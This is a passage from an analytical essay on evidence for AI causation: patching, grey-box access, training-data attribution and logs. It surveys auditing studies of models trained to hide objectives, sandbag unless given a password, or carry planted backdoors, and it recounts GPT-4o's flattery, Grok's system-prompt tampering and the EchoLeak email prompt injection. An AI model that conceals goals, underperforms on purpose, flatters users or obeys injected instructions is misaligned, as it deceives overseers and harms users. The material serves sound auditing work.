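| Despairing message, with A copied from the neutral run | 0 | 1 | 2 | Agrees |
| Despairing message, with B copied from the neutral run | 1 | 0 | −2 | Disagrees |

An evaluator who only reads the activations sees runs like the first two. A and B both predict the reply perfectly in those runs, and reading another million messages would not show which one affects it, because despair drives both. Studies of heavy users have the same confounding. Patching avoids it by changing one number while keeping the message the same. The third run shows that A makes no difference. The fourth shows that the chatbot would have disagreed if B had been 0, so B was a but-for cause of its agreement.

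*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) draws the same distinction between information that is present in a network and information that the network uses. Evaluators often test whether information is present by using a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. A probe on A would work perfectly but would not show why the chatbot agreed.

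Patching also avoids the difficulty with Ann's headache. An evaluator who holds the weights and the random choices fixed can run the model twice on the same message, with a single difference inside the model, and see both outcomes.

Copying B from the neutral run into the despairing one tests whether B was necessary for the reply, while copying it the other way tests whether B was sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that these tests can produce different results. For example, if the chatbot agreed whenever either A or B was 1, replacing either number alone in the despairing run would change nothing, so neither would look like a cause. But copying either one into the neutral run would make the chatbot agree.

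The but-for test has the same problem inside a single model as it has with the forum and the chatbot. Researchers have found backup components in real models that take over when the usual component is disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original component looked only about 30% as important as it was. An evaluator can replace both components at once and see what happens, but nobody can do the same with the events in a man's past.

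Patching results also depend on how the compared inputs differ, so they may not hold for other inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would show where the model represents the language, but might reveal nothing about landmarks.

### What grey-box access adds

Evaluators can answer some of these questions without the weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access and what each allows. It places chain of thought in the black-box level, so a contract that uses the paper's terms may include reasoning text in black-box access.

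Output probabilities make rare replies much easier to study. If a harmful reply comes up one time in 500, an evaluator would need to replay the conversation about 1,500 times for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But if the harmful reply always begins with "You're right" and the harmless ones never do, an evaluator who can see the probabilities can read the 0.2% chance of that opening from a single run. They can then remove one of the man's earlier messages and see whether the probability falls to 0.01% or stays the same. Real replies seldom divide so neatly by their first words, so the evaluator would also have to check what tends to follow each opening.

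The raw chain of thought is a good source of hypotheses. If the model wrote that the user seemed to want reassurance, the evaluator can change whatever suggested this and rerun the conversation. The text isn't proof by itself. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports many behaviours in reasoning models whose causes were hard to predict even after reading the chain of thought, and some cases in which the chain of thought misrepresented those causes.

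Charnock and colleagues also discuss versions of a system without its safeguards, such as a model that hasn't learned to refuse or one with its filters switched off. These let an evaluator compare the full system with the model alone. In the injured man's case, a filter that should have caught his last message may have failed, or there may have been no filter for that kind of message. Running the conversation with and without each safeguard would help to show which, without anyone handing over the weights. This answers much of Casper and colleagues' complaint that outsiders can't study the parts of a system separately, but it doesn't help with causes inside the model.

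### Do evaluators with internal access find more?

Several research groups have tested whether evaluators do better in practice when they have access to a model's weights, usually by training a model to misbehave in a particular way and asking investigators to identify the misbehavior.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model that had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train it, and to hide this. The teams had different levels of access and did not know what they were looking for. Three of the four found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) notes that one way to find it was with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features people can label, and that simply questioning the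 model failed.

The experiment shows that a blind investigation can succeed, but four teams and one model are too few to separate the effects of access to the weights, access to the training data, and each team's skill. Training data can be enough to raise suspicion without any internal tools. When Lamerton and Roger hid a loyalty to a politician in their own models, queries rarely revealed it, and only when the auditor already knew which politician it favored. A language model that screened the training data flagged the suspicious examples.

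Sheshadri and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, in which the same investigator worked with different tools. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russian interests, and not to confess to it. The investigator, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. An examination counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

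| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that starts many texts for the target to continue without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that makes the target write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that supplies the first words of many of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus internal changes meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

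The three best tools were all black-box. Internal tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The same tools made the agent slightly worse on models that had received the stronger training against confessing.

One reason is that the agent often failed to use what a tool had found. In one case, a sparse autoencoder picked out features related to programming competitions in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and never discovered the cheating. Changing the models to make them more honest made things worse, because they then admitted to faults they didn't have. Haiku 4.5 is also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to need less help using their tools.

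These results are less favourable to ordinary black-box access than they first appear, because the three best tools required control over the model's raw text input, including the markers that show whose turn it is to speak. A public chat service may not allow that, and an evaluator limited to one would get a result closer to the 35.5%.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), internal access helped a human team only a little. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on tests unless the input contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as using double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes to look for deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, fewer than coin tosses would on average. The probes detected one of the two models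 that deliberately did badly, but also reacted to the honest models' odd habits.

The second team then got 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune, and its score rose to two out of five. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of both cheating models. But it also improved some of the honest ones, so a jump in performance didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything, and fine-tuning was much better for removing the behaviour than for confirming it.

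Other comparisons gave mixed results. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), internal tools consistently beat ordinary questioning at drawing out secrets, but supplying the first words of the answer worked even better when the auditor asked about the secret directly. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in clinical models. All three internal tools helped an agent find biases about race, but one of them, which pushes the model's activations in a chosen direction, made the agent worse at finding biases about age.

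For small enough models, access to weights may add almost nothing to what an evaluator can learn from queries. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had GPT-6 Astra audit models that predicted how stroke patients would fare from 25 facts about them. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts using queries alone. For two neural networks without planted flaws, the researchers also supplied the weights. The auditor's description then accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions, compared with 94.7% using queries alone. A chatbot accepts far more kinds of input than 25 facts about a patient, so queries alone may not work as well on one.

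Most of these experiments test whether an investigator can find an unknown behaviour. After an injury, the behaviour is usually known, and the investigator needs to find its cause. Karvonen and colleagues' experiment is more relevant because they tried to explain the unexpected behaviour they found in ordinary models, by editing the prompt. Google's Gemma 3, for example, misdescribed what a short piece of code did in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed two values in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 replies, so the names had caused it. An investigation like this cost one or two dollars and needed only black-box access.

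The researchers then asked another AI agent to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour, with or without three tools that read activations. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but one tool describes activations in plain English, and its descriptions linked the two causally for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. We would expect this from the toy chatbot example, because these tools only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues left out patching and steering, which alter activations, because an agent that could intervene in the model could come close to running the experiment it was meant to predict, so their result doesn't count against patching.

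Tools that read activations may still improve. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested plain-English descriptions of activations on two questions an investigator might ask: whether a hint had misled a model, and whether the model had silently made something up. Their changes to the tool produced better answers and fewer false claims, although longer training made it worse at some of the tasks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' inner workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough for the most serious failures, and they list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks.

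### Planted behaviour that nobody can find

Better tools would not remove every limit on what evaluators can detect. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a dishonest developer can hide some behaviours even from an evaluator who has the whole model.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a backdoor. Anyone who knows the secret key can make a tiny change to an application, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested, and the model will approve it. The company could sell these changes to applicants. The bank wants to know whether its model contains a backdoor.

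Goldwasser and colleagues give two main constructions. One works on any model. It adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the details of the application. A digital signature is a code that proves a message came from the holder of a secret key, and nobody without the key can forge one in any realistic amount of time. An evaluator who could query both the original model and the altered one would therefore never find an application on which they differed. This result concerns black-box access, and someone with the weights might notice the added check.

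The other construction also defeats white-box access. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data but tampers with the random numbers the method uses. An evaluator who has the weights and all the training data still has no efficient test that can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model. Like most proofs in cryptography, the proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. It covers only two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a neural network with a single hidden layer. It doesn't show that someone could do the same to a chatbot, but it does rule out a general guarantee that inspecting the weights will reveal every backdoor.

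The outlook is better for backdoors that an attacker plants by mislabelling training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an evaluator with the weights can reconstruct the rule that triggers such a backdoor, given as many labelled examples of triggering and harmless inputs as the attacker used. If the attacker's model learned the rule from those examples, the evaluator's model will learn it from a similar set. But the evaluator has to obtain the examples, and reconstructing a known backdoor is different from discovering one.

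Evaluators investigating a harm have an advantage over routine auditors because they may already have an input that triggered the behaviour. Suppose the bank discovers a bad loan and still has the application. An evaluator can rerun it, change the last digits to ordinary ones, and see the decision change, which establishes that the digits caused the approval. But the evaluator may still not know whether the model's sensitivity to those digits came from fraud or an accident of training, since tiny changes to an input can also fool honestly trained models.

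### Causal questions that need the weights

Weights also contain no record of any particular event. A chatbot's weights are the same for every user, and eight months of talking to the man may not have changed them, so an evaluator still needs the logs to know what happened that night. The weights don't show where a behaviour came from, either. Researchers have methods for tracing behaviour to particular training examples, but these generally require the training data as well.

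Access to the weights can help an evaluator separate causes that always occur together in the input. Suppose the chatbot agreed with the man's darkest messages. It may have detected his despair and learned that agreement soothes people, or it may agree with anyone who repeats the same view for long enough. Testing messages that are repetitive but cheerful, or despairing but new, would not settle which explanation applies to his conversation. He inevitably repeated himself over eight months of despair, and removing the repetition would change the conversation in many other ways. With patching, the evaluator can leave the conversation as it was, weaken only the model's internal representation of despair, and see whether the model still agrees. This depends on finding a representation that corresponds to despair and little else, which researchers can't yet do reliably.

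Whether a model agrees with a despairing user because it detects the despair, or because it agrees with everyone, could affect how a court judges its design. In the first case, training has led the model to treat vulnerable people differently. In the second, the fault is more general, and a safeguard aimed at despairing users would leave the cause in place.

Weights can also provide evidence that a model did not respond to something. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare its replies to conservatives and liberals, and further conversations might always reveal a difference that earlier ones did not. With the weights, the auditor can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the information isn't there, the model can't be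 acting on it. One classifier's failure is not conclusive, because a better one might succeed, but the evidence grows stronger as better classifiers also fail.

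## The case for access to training data and development records

Suppose an evaluator patches the injured man's chatbot and finds that it agreed with him because it detected his despair. The evaluator still doesn't know why the chatbot learned to do that. The developer may have trained it on thousands of conversations in which a counsellor calms callers by agreeing with them. Or the developer may have rewarded replies that users liked, and despairing users liked agreement. Either history could produce the same replies and very similar weights, so the evaluator needs the training data and the developer's records to tell which happened.

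This is the main argument for outside-the-box access when evaluators need to determine whether a design choice caused the harm. People have argued longest about training data in copyright and privacy disputes, where the simpler question is whether the developer trained the model on a particular text.

### Guessing whether a text was in the training data

An author who suspects that a developer trained a model on her book usually can't see the training data. She can try membership inference, which is guessing from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training set. Models tend to predict text from their training set better than other text. The usual measure of this is the loss, which is low when the model gives each next word a high probability.

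Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained a second model to recognise how a model's predictions differ between records it trained on and records it didn't. They showed the method could work against models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where a person's presence alone can reveal something private.

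*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that a low loss on the author's book can't support an accusation against the developer of a large commercial model. The loss might be low only because her prose is easy to predict. She has to show that it is lower than it would have been if the developer had left the book out, and, as with Ann's headache, she can't observe what would have happened. To measure how often she would accuse a developer wrongly, she would have to train the same model many times without the book and count how often the loss came out as low. She can't do that, because she doesn't know what else was in the training set or exactly how the developer trained the model, and she couldn't afford to repeat the training anyway.

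Researchers have tried several substitutes for a model trained without the disputed data, and Zhang and colleagues find flaws in all of them. To test whether a model trained on a newspaper's articles, the newspaper can compare the model's loss on an old article with its loss on articles published after the developer stopped collecting data. But newer articles mention newer events, so the model may predict them worse even if it trained on none of the newspaper's work. Comparing articles from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces this problem. But if the developer last copied the newspaper's website a year before the cutoff, the training data could include thousands of older articles and none of those tested.

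An author could instead test whether a model predicts her published text more easily than drafts she never released. Zhang and colleagues explain the flaw in this test by imagining that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had trained on no part of the books would still predict the Harry Potter version more easily, because their publication led to reviews, fan fiction and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter, which ended up in the training data. Similarly, authors who sued OpenAI proved little by showing that ChatGPT could summarise their books, since it could have learned the plots from Wikipedia.

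*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that these attacks often flag records as training data when they only resemble it. A developer in court could run the accuser's method on similar records that it never trained on and show the judge how many the method wrongly flags.

### Planted strings and copied passages

Zhang and colleagues accept some other kinds of proof, such as having the owner of a text plant a random string in it before publishing.

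Suppose the operators of a support forum for people with depression worry that AI developers are copying its pages. They generate 1,000 random strings of letters and digits, pick one at random, and hide it in a page's code, where only an automated crawler is likely to read it. A year later, they measure a chatbot's loss on all 1,000 strings and find that the hidden string has the lowest loss.

If the developer never used the page, the forum's random choice of string can't have affected the model. Some strings may still be easier for the model to predict than others, but the forum had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the one that ranks first, so a first-place result gives p = 0.001. More generally, if the planted string ranks kth among N strings, the chance of it ranking that high or higher is p = k/N, so tenth place would give 0.01. Nobody has to retrain the model, because the 999 unused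 strings provide a comparison that isn't available for a real book.

The calculation is valid only if the forum chose the string at random and the string didn't spread to other pages. The forum also has to report all its tests. If it planted strings in 20 pages and reported only the best result, the chance that at least one would rank first by luck would be about 2%. The forum also needs the model's output probabilities to calculate the loss, which requires at least grey-box access.

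Owners can also watermark ordinary prose by slightly favouring words from a randomly chosen list, then test whether the model favours those words too. According to Zhang and colleagues, this can work even when only 5% of the training text carries the watermark.

Neither method helps with text that a developer has already collected. The best evidence that a model trained on such text is verbatim extraction, in which an evaluator gives the model the opening of an article and the model continues it word for word. The New York Times used such evidence when it sued OpenAI. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the chance of a coincidence is at most about the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. With 1,000 prompts and a billion plausible continuations, that is one in a million. The estimate is rough because it treats all continuations as equally likely, but coincidence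 is a poor explanation for several sentences of unpredictable prose. However, the model may have learned the passage from another website that quoted it, and a model that can't recite a text may still have trained on it.

A developer with a searchable copy of its training data could settle most of these arguments in an afternoon, and courts have ordered some developers to let opposing parties inspect their training data. But finding a text in the data doesn't show that the text caused the harm. A chatbot trained on a forum where people encourage self-harm might have given the injured man the same replies even if the forum had been left out.

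### Tracing behaviour to data

An evaluator can test this directly by retraining the model without the forum's pages, keeping the same settings, and comparing the replies. This is a but-for test of a design cause. Since training involves some randomness, the evaluator should train several models with the pages and several without.

Doing this for every training example is usually impossible, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, because each example requires a new training run. It would also miss redundant causes, such as a thousand pages that all contain the same lesson. Data Shapley, a method from game theory, addresses this redundancy by averaging an example's contribution over many different subsets of the data. But even 20 blocks of data have more than a million subsets, and *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes the computation such methods require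 as infeasible for even moderately sized models.

Influence functions are a way to estimate the result of retraining without doing it. Let f be something the evaluator wants to explain, such as the logarithm of the probability of a harmful reply. If the developer removed training example z and retrained, then

change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where θ is the model's weights, n is the number of training examples, and L(z, θ) is the loss on z.

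The formula is easiest to understand from right to left. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) shows which way z was pulling the weights during training. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average loss curves upwards as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse turns the pull into an estimate of how far the weights would move without z. They would move least in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving that way would quickly raise the loss on the other examples. ∇f(θ) then converts that movement into a change in the probability of the harmful reply.

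A toy model with one weight shows the calculation. The weight is a score from 0 to 10 for how readily a chatbot agrees with people, and training sets it to the average score of ten examples. Nine examples score 0 and one scores 10, so the trained weight is 1. If the loss is half the squared difference between the weight and the example's score, the gradient for the example that scores 10 is 1 − 10 = −9, and H is 1. We want to explain the weight itself, so ∇f is also 1. The formula gives −9/10, which predicts that the weight would fall from 1 to 0.1 without that example. Retraining on the other nine gives 0, so the estimate is off by 0.1.

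The errors can be much worse for large models. The loss is no longer a simple bowl with one lowest point, and developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The Hessian of a model with eight billion weights has 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* cites several studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites others in which the estimates for language models only weakly matched the actual effects of removing or reweighting the examples.

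Influence scores can also be hard to interpret. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that a training example may get a high score because of some other feature it shares with the reply. If an evaluator traced one of the chatbot's replies to a page about self-harm, the page might have scored highly only because both were informal and used the word "you" a lot. Different methods can give different answers, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. An evaluator would do better to use influence functions to find suspicious data and then test the suspicion by retraining the model, even if they repeat only the last stage of training.

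All of this requires the training data, and retraining also requires the developer's code and settings. The hidden-objective experiment couldn't separate the value of the training data from that of the weights, but some real cases show more clearly what evaluators can learn from records.

### A health program that predicted costs

The clearest case involves a commercial program that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied it at a large hospital that automatically put patients forward if their risk scores were in the top 3%. The program didn't use race as an input, but at that threshold Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients with the same score.

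An outsider with the scores and the medical records could have discovered this disparity, but might have blamed it on a shortage of Black patients in the training data or on an input that stood in for race. Obermeyer and colleagues write that without the training data, the objective and the prediction method, researchers "can only guess" at the mechanism.

The researchers could explain the program's racial bias because they knew the developer had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they had worse access to care and less reason to trust it. The program therefore underestimated how sick Black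 patients were, even though it predicted their costs accurately.

The researchers then trained three models of their own in the same way, changing only what each had to predict:

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs among its top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions among its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
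| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

In this retraining test, the choice of what to predict nearly doubled or halved the share of Black patients at the top of the list. The three models were reconstructions that used one hospital's patients, so by themselves they didn't prove that the commercial program would behave the same way. But the manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. When it worked with the researchers to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, the bias fell by 84%.

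Obermeyer and colleagues got their data through the hospital and had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their study. The developer therefore isn't always the only possible source of development information.

### Missing young people in Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model to rank people on welfare by their risk of fraud, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports asked for the model, its code and its training data. According to *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, the city eventually handed over the code and the model but refused to release the training data, citing privacy. It sent charts summarising the data instead, and the journalists found the real data, without names, accidentally left in the charts' source code.

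With the model file, the investigators could run the paired tests that nobody could run on COMPAS. They made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. The model was 1.25 times as likely to flag the same people when they were listed as women. Age affected the scores more than any other input, and younger people scored higher.

An outsider with only the model would have learned that much, and might have assumed that the city had good evidence of fraud by young people. But the training data contained only 52 people under 27, where a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. About half the people in the data were labeled for some kind of illegality, compared with 21% in a random sample, partly because the city had added people it had investigated after anonymous tips or for belonging to a particular group.

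The journalists still couldn't fully explain why the model rated young people as more likely to commit fraud, because the city never gave them the fraud labels. If 40 of the 52 young people had a fraud label, the model probably learned this pattern from a tiny, skewed sample. If only ten did, there must be another cause. With the labels, the journalists could also have checked whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others.

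According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the code included a script for checking whether the model flagged certain groups too often, and the city said it had never run the script. Testing the model could not have revealed that the script existed.

### Illegal images in a public dataset

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, compiled by a non-profit organisation. Because it was public, researchers could examine some of the data behind Stable Diffusion, an image generator, without asking the company that made it. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the dataset for images of child sexual abuse, partly by comparing digital fingerprints with those of known images. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images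 Removed*, the search found 3,226 suspected images, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the researchers checked only about 32 million entries, less than 1% of the dataset, and considered their count far too low.

Without the dataset, someone who found that an image generator could produce such material might have reasonably concluded that it was combining the concepts of children and sex, which doesn't require any illegal images in the training data. Thiel showed that the dataset contained illegal images, but not that they gave the generator this ability. The report, which 404 Media quotes, says that such images probably influence a model's output but don't necessarily add much to its ability to combine the two concepts.

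The public list also doesn't show exactly what Stable Diffusion trained on. Its developer, Stability AI, said it had filtered the data first, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). Checking that would require the company's filtered list. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024) reports that LAION released a new version of the dataset in 2024 with thousands of links removed. Someone with the original training settings could in principle train a model on the new version and see how much difference the removed images make.

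### Flattery that OpenAI could not fully explain

Sometimes the developer has every record and still doesn't know the cause. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. Outsiders could tell that the update was responsible, because the flattery began when it was released and stopped when it was withdrawn, but they couldn't tell which part of the update had caused it.

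OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), posted on 29 April, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) said the GPT-4o update had combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, but it called this an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part".

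Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Suppose flattery appears only when the new feedback reward and the memory change are both present. Testing either change alone would reveal no problem, but removing either from the final model would stop the flattery, so both would be but-for causes. To check for such an interaction, OpenAI could train eight versions of the model, one for each combination of the three changes. Its explanation doesn't mention any such experiment.

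The records are much clearer about the decision to release the update. OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery. The results of its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, but some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway. A court deciding whether OpenAI was careless might care more about that decision than about which reward signal caused the harm.

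### An overnight change to Grok's instructions

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people on X asked about other things, including a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The next day, xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The change, which bypassed the company's review process, instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports.

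Access to the weights would not have helped here, because the system prompt is not part of them. An evaluator who downloaded the model and ran it without the prompt would probably have seen nothing unusual. Black-box evidence was more useful, because a fixation that appears overnight, affects unrelated questions and disappears within hours looks much more like a change of instructions than a new round of training. But outsiders couldn't have known what the instruction said, who wrote it or whether management had approved it. Even xAI's statement left some of this unclear. Newsday attributed the change to an employee, while Gizmodo noted that the statement's wording seemed to avoid saying that an employee was responsible.

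Outside testers detected a later change to Grok but could not confirm its cause. In October 2025, researchers gave the chatbot a prompt about ethnonationalist pseudoscience and recorded scores for how far it endorsed the material. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that the scores on Grok's website ranged from 10 to 92, with an average of 33. Two weeks later, they were all between 70 and 75. The average score through the developer interface stayed at about 25. This suggests that xAI changed something about the website rather than the underlying model, but xAI published no explanation.

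*Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that users who see only the replies can easily blame the model for what its instructions made it do. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Publishing them should have made such mistakes less likely. But in July 2025, when xAI blamed part of a system prompt for a series of antisemitic posts, the programmer Simon Willison found that part missing from the published history. He suggested that xAI publish each new prompt automatically instead of by hand.

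### Cost, secrecy and unclear answers

Developers can object that access to their data and records is expensive, gives away trade secrets, and often fails to identify the cause anyway.

The expense depends on the question. Retraining a large model is extremely expensive, but Obermeyer and colleagues' main discovery depended on one fact about what the program predicted, and Thiel found illegal images after checking a small fraction of LAION-5B. In Rotterdam, the journalists spent nearly two years just obtaining the material. According to The Markup (2023), the public did not get a full picture of how the model worked until six years after the city introduced it. Much of that delay came from the lack of access, so clearer rights to the records would have reduced it.

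The worry about trade secrets is more serious, because competitors would learn a lot from a list of a developer's data sources and reward signals. An evaluator can often ask for less. They might need only the list of changes in one update and the test results for each to investigate the flattery, and only the text of one prompt and the record of who edited it to investigate Grok. OpenAI and xAI each published some of this information within days. But a narrow request works only if the evaluator knows what to ask for, and the journalists in Rotterdam didn't know about the unused script until they had the code.

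Even in the GPT-4o case, the best example for the view that records leave causes unclear, the records narrowed the possible explanations to a few named changes, which someone would need to design a retraining test. A stronger objection is that outsiders never saw the records in the GPT-4o and Grok cases. They saw explanations that the companies wrote under public pressure and that no evaluator checked. Those explanations are much weaker evidence than the data and code that journalists examined in Rotterdam.

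Development records also can't show which version of a system a particular person used. OpenAI began releasing the flattering update on 24 April 2025, changed its system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the old model on 28 April, which took about a day. Someone harmed that week could have been using the old model, the new one, or the new one with the changed system prompt.

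## The case for access to logs of what happened

A log that recorded the model version with every reply would show which model a ChatGPT user was talking to in the last week of April 2025. Incident investigators tend to ask for logs first because specific causation is about a single event, whereas tests, weights and training data show how a system tends to behave. Suppose tests show that the injured man's chatbot encourages self-harm in 2% of its replies to despairing messages. He may have received several such replies on the night he hurt himself, or none. An investigator could find out from the log in minutes, provided nobody had altered it.

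### Matching causes to records

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out the records an investigator needs for each kind of cause. It covers agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account, though much of its framework also fits chatbots. The framework draws on aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the pilot's mistake back to the conditions in the cockpit and how the airline ran its operations.

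| Kind of cause | What it covers | Example | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data, training methods, system prompt, scaffolding | The developer rewarded agreeable answers | System documentation, change logs, system prompts, logs from filters |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information the agent received | A web page contained hidden instructions | User's messages, pages and files the agent read, information about its tools |
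| Cognitive errors | Faults in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting | The agent took the page's instructions for its user's | Chain of thought, replies and actions |

Scaffolding is the ordinary program code around a model. It assembles the model's input, runs filters and passes the model's commands to tools. System factors are causes that lie in the system's design. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to mean visible faults in what an agent does, without assuming that agents think like people.

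One incident can involve all three. If instructions in a web page lead an agent to send private data to a stranger, a better filter, a block on that page, or a model that ignored such instructions might each have prevented the leak. Each failure would then be a but-for cause, and different people can fix them. The developer can retrain the model, while a customer may only be able to block the page.

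The framework is a checklist of hypotheses and doesn't measure how much each cause contributed. Ezell and colleagues also haven't tested whether investigators who use it reach better conclusions. But they are right that outsiders rarely have the records to check any of these hypotheses. Public incident databases rely on news stories and voluntary reports, which seldom include logs.

One such database belongs to the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Its entry *ChatGPT Reinforces Paranoia Leading to Connecticut Murder-Suicide* covers Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former Yahoo executive who killed his mother and himself in 2025 after many conversations with ChatGPT. It collects dozens of news stories, each with a short note on why it counts as an AI incident. The chatbot directly led to the deaths according to some notes and contributed only indirectly according to others, although the stories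 all describe the same events.

### What the public facts about EchoLeak leave open

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read an employee's emails and documents. In 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs showed that an attacker could get Copilot to reveal confidential information by emailing someone hidden instructions, even if the recipient did nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

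Ezell and colleagues use the case to see how far public information goes. It establishes a contextual factor, which is that the attacker's instructions were in an inbox Copilot could read. It also establishes a system factor, because Copilot's scaffolding neither caught the instructions on the way in nor stopped the confidential data on the way out. But several more detailed explanations fit these facts, and only records that Microsoft holds could separate them:

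| Possible explanation | What the records would contain if it were true |
|---|---|
| No filter checked the email | No entry for the email in the filter's log |
| A filter checked it and missed the instructions | An entry that rates the email as safe |
| A filter caught the instructions, but the email reached the model anyway | An entry that rates the email as dangerous, and the same email in the model's input |
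| The model mistook the instructions for its user's | Reasoning text that treats them as the user's request |
| The model recognised that they came from someone else, and obeyed | Reasoning text that mentions the outside sender |

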